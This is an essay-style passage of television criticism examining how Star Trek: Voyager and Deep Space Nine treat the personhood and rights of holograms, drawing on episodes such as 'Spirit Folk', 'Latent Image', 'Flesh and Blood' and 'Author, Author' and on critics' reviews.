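*Deep Space Nine* had handled a similar question six years earlier in "Shadowplay" (1994). Odo, the station's shape-shifting security chief, and Jadzia Dax, its science officer, investigate disappearances in an isolated village. They discover that a failing reactor is projecting the village and everyone in it except one old man, Rurigan. He created the village to replace the home he had lost to invaders. When Dax turns the reactor off to repair it, his neighbours vanish, and he is inclined not to bring them back because he thinks they were only holograms.

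According to New Savanna (2019), Odo replies that Rurigan could not have developed feelings for the villagers if they weren't real. He adds that the villagers, including Taya, a girl who knows Rurigan as her grandfather, deserve a chance to live. Dax and Rurigan then bring them all back.

Odo and Janeway both appeal to what a real person feels about holograms. Janeway wants to protect that feeling, while Odo treats it as evidence about the villagers. This isn't very good evidence, because people also grow attached to ships, dolls and characters in novels. But Odo, who has talked to Taya about her missing mother, reaches a conclusion that Janeway avoids. He wants Taya to live for her own sake, whether or not Rurigan still wants the company.

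Odo and Dax also tell the villagers that they are holograms, and persuade them to agree before Dax shuts down the reactor. Voyager's crew could not have done this in Fair Haven without abandoning the time-travel story. The villagers there think they live in Ireland, so they can hardly say what they would like the crew to do about the holodeck's power.

At the end of the episode, Torres limits the program's running time. According to Wikipedia's *Spirit Folk*, the crew have one last drink at the bar before shutting it down. A pause need not harm anybody, provided the computer saves the villagers' memories and someone starts the program again. Michael went from a conversation with Janeway to the control room without noticing any time in between. So the villagers wouldn't experience the "bleak and empty void" that the m0vie blog imagines while the program is stopped.

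But according to the blog, the series never mentions the town again. Paris's next creation is a cinema with no inhabitants. If the crew never restart the villagers, and the villagers are persons, they have lost the rest of their lives without a chance to object.

### How critics took the comedy

Most critics disliked "Spirit Folk" without discussing the villagers' rights. DeCandido gave it zero, chiefly for its stereotypes and its technology, and in his survey of the sixth season he tied it with "Fair Haven" as the year's worst episode. Hines found it soothing after a day's work but "terribly taxing in its brainlessness". Wikipedia reports that the website Den of Geek ranked it last of the 23 Star Trek episodes Fuller had written by then. Epsicokhan called it an "idiotic farce" and preferred "Flesh and Blood" because its writers, who included Fuller, had thought about the issues it raised.

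The episode has a few partial defenders. WhatCulture's *10 Worst Holodeck Episodes* ranks it ninth but says it isn't as bad as people might think. The article praises the cast's commitment and Jay Chattaway's music, some of which earned an Emmy nomination, and finds no meanness in the tone.

The m0vie blog disagrees about the tone, calling the episode an existential horror disguised as an unfunny comedy. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting under DeCandido's rewatch, was surprised that Fuller had written something so banal. He would have expected a macabre twist from the future creator of *Dead Like Me* and *Pushing Daisies*. He half wondered whether Fuller was deliberately mocking everything wrong with holodeck stories, but thought that if so, the attempt had failed. The blog favors a version told from the villagers' side, with no scenes among the crew. Fuller could still have made that version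 funny, but he would have had to decide what it was like to be Maggie.

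## The Doctor and Voyager's stories about the rights of holograms

The Doctor, who plays Fair Haven's priest, Father Mulligan, is a hologram like the villagers, but he also runs the ship's hospital, and nobody aboard would leave him in a field overnight. *Voyager* has no general rule for which holograms deserve such consideration. Its writers returned to the question several times, usually through the Doctor, and used a different test each time. The people of Fair Haven would pass some of these tests and fail others, but nobody in the crew thinks of applying them to the village.

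### The missing patient in "Latent Image"

Janeway had faced the question a year before she met Michael. In "Latent Image" (1999), the Doctor finds traces of an operation on Harry Kim that he can't remember performing. He sets his camera to catch whoever has been tampering with his memory, and it photographs Janeway. Eighteen months earlier, an alien had shot Kim and another young officer, Ensign Jetal. The Doctor could save only one of them, and their chances were equal. He chose Kim, and Jetal died. He believed he had favoured a friend, and he dwelt on the choice until he could no longer do his job. Janeway had his memories of these events deleted, and she plans to delete them again now that he has found out.

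*Holo-Pursuits* (Parrent, 2017), a doctoral thesis on Star Trek's holograms, quotes much of the argument that follows. The Doctor asks Janeway how she would like it if he operated on her without her consent. She says she could live with it if the operation saved her life. Janeway tells Seven of Nine, another crew member, that the Doctor is more like a replicator, the machine that makes her coffee, than like them.

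Seven still carries some hardware from the Borg, a collective of part-machine beings that took her as a child and rebuilt her. In DeCandido's recap, *Latent Image* (2021), she asks whether Janeway will disregard her wishes in the same way if something similar happens to her. She also points out that Janeway allowed the Doctor to outgrow his programming and is now abandoning him because of it. Janeway relents and tells the Doctor the whole story. For two weeks, somebody sits with him around the clock while he tries to come to terms with it.

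Seven argues that the Doctor has grown beyond what his designers intended, and that the people who encouraged him owe him some help when it goes badly. Her argument closely fits Michael too. Janeway had asked for a more curious man and got one, but Paris and Kim treat his new awareness as a fault and try to remove it, as Janeway first did with the Doctor's distress.

The crew could reply that the Doctor had been developing visibly for years, whereas Michael changed within days and his filters were broken. Restoring the filters also needn't have erased his memories. But Janeway had been equally sure that the Doctor was malfunctioning until Seven talked her out of it, and nobody argued for Michael as Seven had for the Doctor.

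Janeway later asks Torres whether, having given the Doctor a soul, they have the right to take it away. Torres replies that they gave him personality subroutines. Parrent notices that even when Janeway is being generous, she keeps the power to decide who has a soul. The Doctor wins his case because somebody Janeway respects argues with her.

### Father Mulligan and his parishioners

The Doctor was the obvious person to argue for Michael. In "Fair Haven", when Janeway worries about loving a hologram, he tells her that Michael is as real as she needs him to be. In the TrekToday article *Beyond the Subroutines*, Davenport (2001) takes their conversation as evidence that the Doctor considers himself and other holograms as real as flesh and blood. He may well believe that, but his advice makes Michael's reality depend on Janeway's needs, and he would hardly accept that description of himself.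 The advice is kind to Janeway, who is lonely, but it doesn't help Michael if she loses interest.

In "Spirit Folk" the Doctor hears the villagers' fears as their priest and lies to them about Maggie, though he changes her back, which Paris hadn't bothered to do. Chakotay, Torres and Janeway all give opinions on what to do with the village, but the Doctor makes no case for the villagers' rights. He returns to the village as Father Mulligan and loses his mobile emitter to Michael.

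The Doctor had been careless with other holograms. In "Real Life" (1997), which Parrent also discusses, he creates a wife, a son and a daughter to learn about family life. Torres finds them too perfect and makes them more difficult. When his daughter, Belle, is dying of an injury, he stops the program so that he won't have to watch her die. Paris persuades him to return, mostly by telling him what he will miss. The Doctor's grief may be genuine, but he had created Belle for his own education and could decide whether her program resumed.

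More charitably, the Doctor may know, better than his human colleagues could, that Belle and the villagers are much simpler than he is. If so, he never explains how he can tell, though an explanation would have helped everyone else aboard.

### The prey and the workers in "Flesh and Blood"

Nine months after "Spirit Folk", the Doctor deserts his ship for holograms he has just met. They exist because Janeway gave holodeck technology to the Hirogen, a species of hunters, hoping that simulated prey would help them build a less violent society. The Hirogen gave the prey more advanced abilities and programmed them to fight back. Some of these holograms, led by one named Iden, have escaped.

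Iden's people give the Doctor the memories of one of their own, so he experiences being hunted by a Hirogen who enjoys the chase. Epsicokhan observed that perhaps nothing helps a person understand somebody's plight like living through it. The Doctor then joins the rebels. According to theLogBook's episode guide, he gives them a way to escape Voyager's pursuit, and they then kidnap Torres, whose expertise he has been praising.

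The Doctor, unlike Maggie, was never left with a memory of being a cow. Calling him a hypocrite would be too simple, because the rebels had advantages that the villagers lacked. They knew they were holograms, could describe what people had done to them, and asked for his help. The people of Fair Haven thought he was a spirit and wanted him gone.

Davenport thinks the story is about choice. He argues that once holograms are free of the subroutines that limit their development, they are responsible for what they do, and that neither Janeway, who supplied the technology, nor the Hirogen, who altered it, is to blame for Iden's crimes. His best example is Kejal, a rebel engineer who turns against Iden for the common good. The same principle applies to the Doctor, who would rather blame a malfunction for his desertion. Janeway doesn't switch him off or reset him, so he has to live with what he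 did, as a human officer would, though Davenport thinks a human officer might have gone to the brig.

Michael does well by this test. He chooses to hide what he knows and to side with his neighbours, and he later helps to make peace. But nobody holds him or his neighbours responsible for taking hostages. This could mean that Janeway considers them faulty equipment, or that she forgives them because they were frightened and the crew had given them good reason to be.

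Iden, who assumes that every hologram is a potential comrade, kills the crew of another ship to free its holograms, which turn out to be rudimentary workers. The villagers would have disappointed him less, since they gossip, remember and draw conclusions. But before their filters failed, Michael could not have understood a speech about holographic liberation, and Iden might have dismissed him as a drone too. A visitor can't reliably judge a hologram's abilities while its software keeps it from showing them.

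At the end, Iden hides in the Doctor's mobile emitter. The Doctor finds him and shoots him when he won't back down. According to TrekCore's character guide, Iden's program can't be recovered. Kejal takes over as leader. In "Spirit Folk", Michael had used the same device to reach Voyager's bridge, where he talked with the captain.

The m0vie blog's review of "Author, Author" complains that Janeway never considers whether Iden might be right and is more troubled by the dead Hirogen than by what they did to their prey. The first complaint is weaker than the second, because Iden has murdered people by the end and Janeway could have thought him fully a person and still tried to stop him.

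### Janeway's failing or Starfleet's

Davenport, writing six weeks after the broadcast, connects Janeway's attitude to the rebels with her romance in "Fair Haven". He argues that she refused to treat Michael as a real person and so isolated herself even while she enjoyed his company. In "Flesh and Blood" she sees the rebels only as offshoots of her own mistakes. He calls this "one of Janeway's strongest human failings" and attributes it to guilt and a need to be in control.

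Parrent looks for the cause in Starfleet, the exploratory and military service to which Voyager belongs. She describes holograms as a "subordinate or subaltern class". The term "subaltern" comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Through the work of the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, it has come to describe people whom a ruling group both controls and speaks for. Parrent compares holograms with colonised peoples and with animals, which humans also use without their consent.

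She also notes that the Doctor speaks up for holograms he meets on the journey but accepts the position of those on his own ship. She attributes this to his privileged place among them, his view that the less advanced ones are unimportant, and his Starfleet programming, which makes him follow Starfleet's values. The first two reasons fit his conduct in Fair Haven, but the third is hard to reconcile with "Flesh and Blood", where he breaks with Starfleet altogether. Parrent also calls the holograms he defends alien, but Iden's people come from technology that Janeway gave away, so they are more closely related to Michael than the word suggests.

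Parrent discusses Fair Haven only briefly. She describes Janeway's power to rewrite Michael and says Janeway loses interest because he has no depth or originality. That doesn't fit "Spirit Folk", where the two are together again. Parrent also says the villagers, like Moriarty, become aware of the long periods when their program is off. Moriarty does complain of this, but Michael never notices a gap.

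Her larger idea still holds despite these errors. Michael speaks to the captain, and she listens. But as long as he believes her time-travel story, he can object only to the crew's visits, not to being edited or switched off. Davenport explains why the captain keeps quiet, and Parrent explains why Michael can do so little about it.

### The novelist and the miners in "Author, Author"

By the time of "Author, Author", first broadcast on 18 April 2001, the Doctor has written a holonovel in support of holograms' rights. *Photons Be Free* is a story for the player to act out on a holodeck. The player becomes an emergency medical hologram on the starship *Vortex*, whose crew closely resembles Voyager's. The ship's captain shoots a badly injured man so that the medical hologram will have time to treat an officer with mild concussion. The Doctor's mobile emitter appears in the story as a heavy backpack.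 Janeway protests that the real emitter liberates him, and the Doctor explains that the backpack is a metaphor.

According to TrekCore's *Author, Author Synopsis*, reprinted from the official Star Trek site, the Doctor wants to draw attention to his "brothers", the other holograms of his model, whom Starfleet has put to menial work. In a passage from *Gender and Sexuality in Star Trek* quoted by the m0vie blog, David Greven sees the novel as the work of a fully developed radical. But the Doctor's radicalism has limits, because his protest against the mistreatment of holograms ignores the ones in his own novel. The man the captain shoots is also a hologram, and she shoots him again whenever somebody plays the first chapter.

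The Doctor's publisher, Ardon Broht, releases the first draft of the Doctor's holonovel without permission and argues that a hologram has no rights. Janeway requests a hearing, which the crew attend over a new link to Earth. She tells the Doctor, "You have the same rights as every other member of this crew", a line Lauren Busser (2020) quotes in *'Author, Author' Can Teach Us A Lot About A.I. and Copyright*. When Broht compares him to a replicator, as Janeway had done two years earlier, the security officer Tuvok replies that he has never met a replicator that could compose music or perform microsurgery.

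The crew give examples of the Doctor's creativity, ambition, friendship and fallibility. In DeCandido's recap, these include the time he disobeyed Janeway to help Iden's rebels, so the crew use his worst betrayal of them to support his case.

The arbitrator grants the Doctor the rights of an artist and orders Broht to recall every copy. The Twelfth Guarantee, a provision of Federation law, defines an artist as a person who creates an original artistic work. The arbitrator declines to rule that the Doctor is a person, so he extends the definition of "artist" to include him. He grants no rights to other holograms. One of TrekCore's character pages reports a narrower ruling, that Broht broke a contract, but the official synopsis, DeCandido and Busser all describe the extended definition.

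Busser calls the ruling a first step towards holographic rights. The Doctor, who has just learned that thousands of copies are already in circulation, calls it "a hollow victory. Pardon the pun." Plagiarism Today's *Copyright in Pop Culture* (2019) raises the questions of how a court would now define an artist and whether an elephant that paints could hold a copyright. DeCandido likes the incomplete victory but can't understand why Tuvok ignores "The Measure of a Man", in which Data had already won a similar case.

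Authorship is a poor test of whether somebody matters, since most people never write a novel. In a dispute over Fair Haven, the ruling would probably favour Paris over the villagers, if it helped anyone, because he created the village as an original work, with Seamus in it. None of the villagers is known to have created anything that the arbitrator would recognise, unless he counted Seamus's stories.

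The last scene takes place four months later on an asteroid, where hundreds of holograms identical to the Doctor are mining dilithium, the crystal that starships use in their engines. One of them recommends *Photons Be Free* to another. DeCandido finds it absurd that anyone in the twenty-fourth century would mine with pickaxes, but the scene shows how little the ruling has changed. The miners have the program the Doctor started with and are still at work, though they may now get some ideas from his book. The m0vie blog points out that the jump forward puts any consequences safely beyond the end of the series.

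### After Voyager

Later writers did not settle on one answer either. Christie Golden's novels *Homecoming* and *The Farther Shore* continue the Doctor's campaign for holographic rights. In the series *Star Trek: Picard*, the Federation bans synths, artificial intelligences with solid bodies, but treats holograms separately. DeCandido finds the distinction maddening, since both are artificial minds, though he adds that most holograms aren't sentient.

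*Star Trek: Starfleet Academy* (2026) takes place about 800 years after Voyager's journey. The Doctor is on the staff, and one of the cadets, SAM, is also a hologram. She knows she is a hologram and can tell her teachers what she wants, which Michael never had the chance to do.
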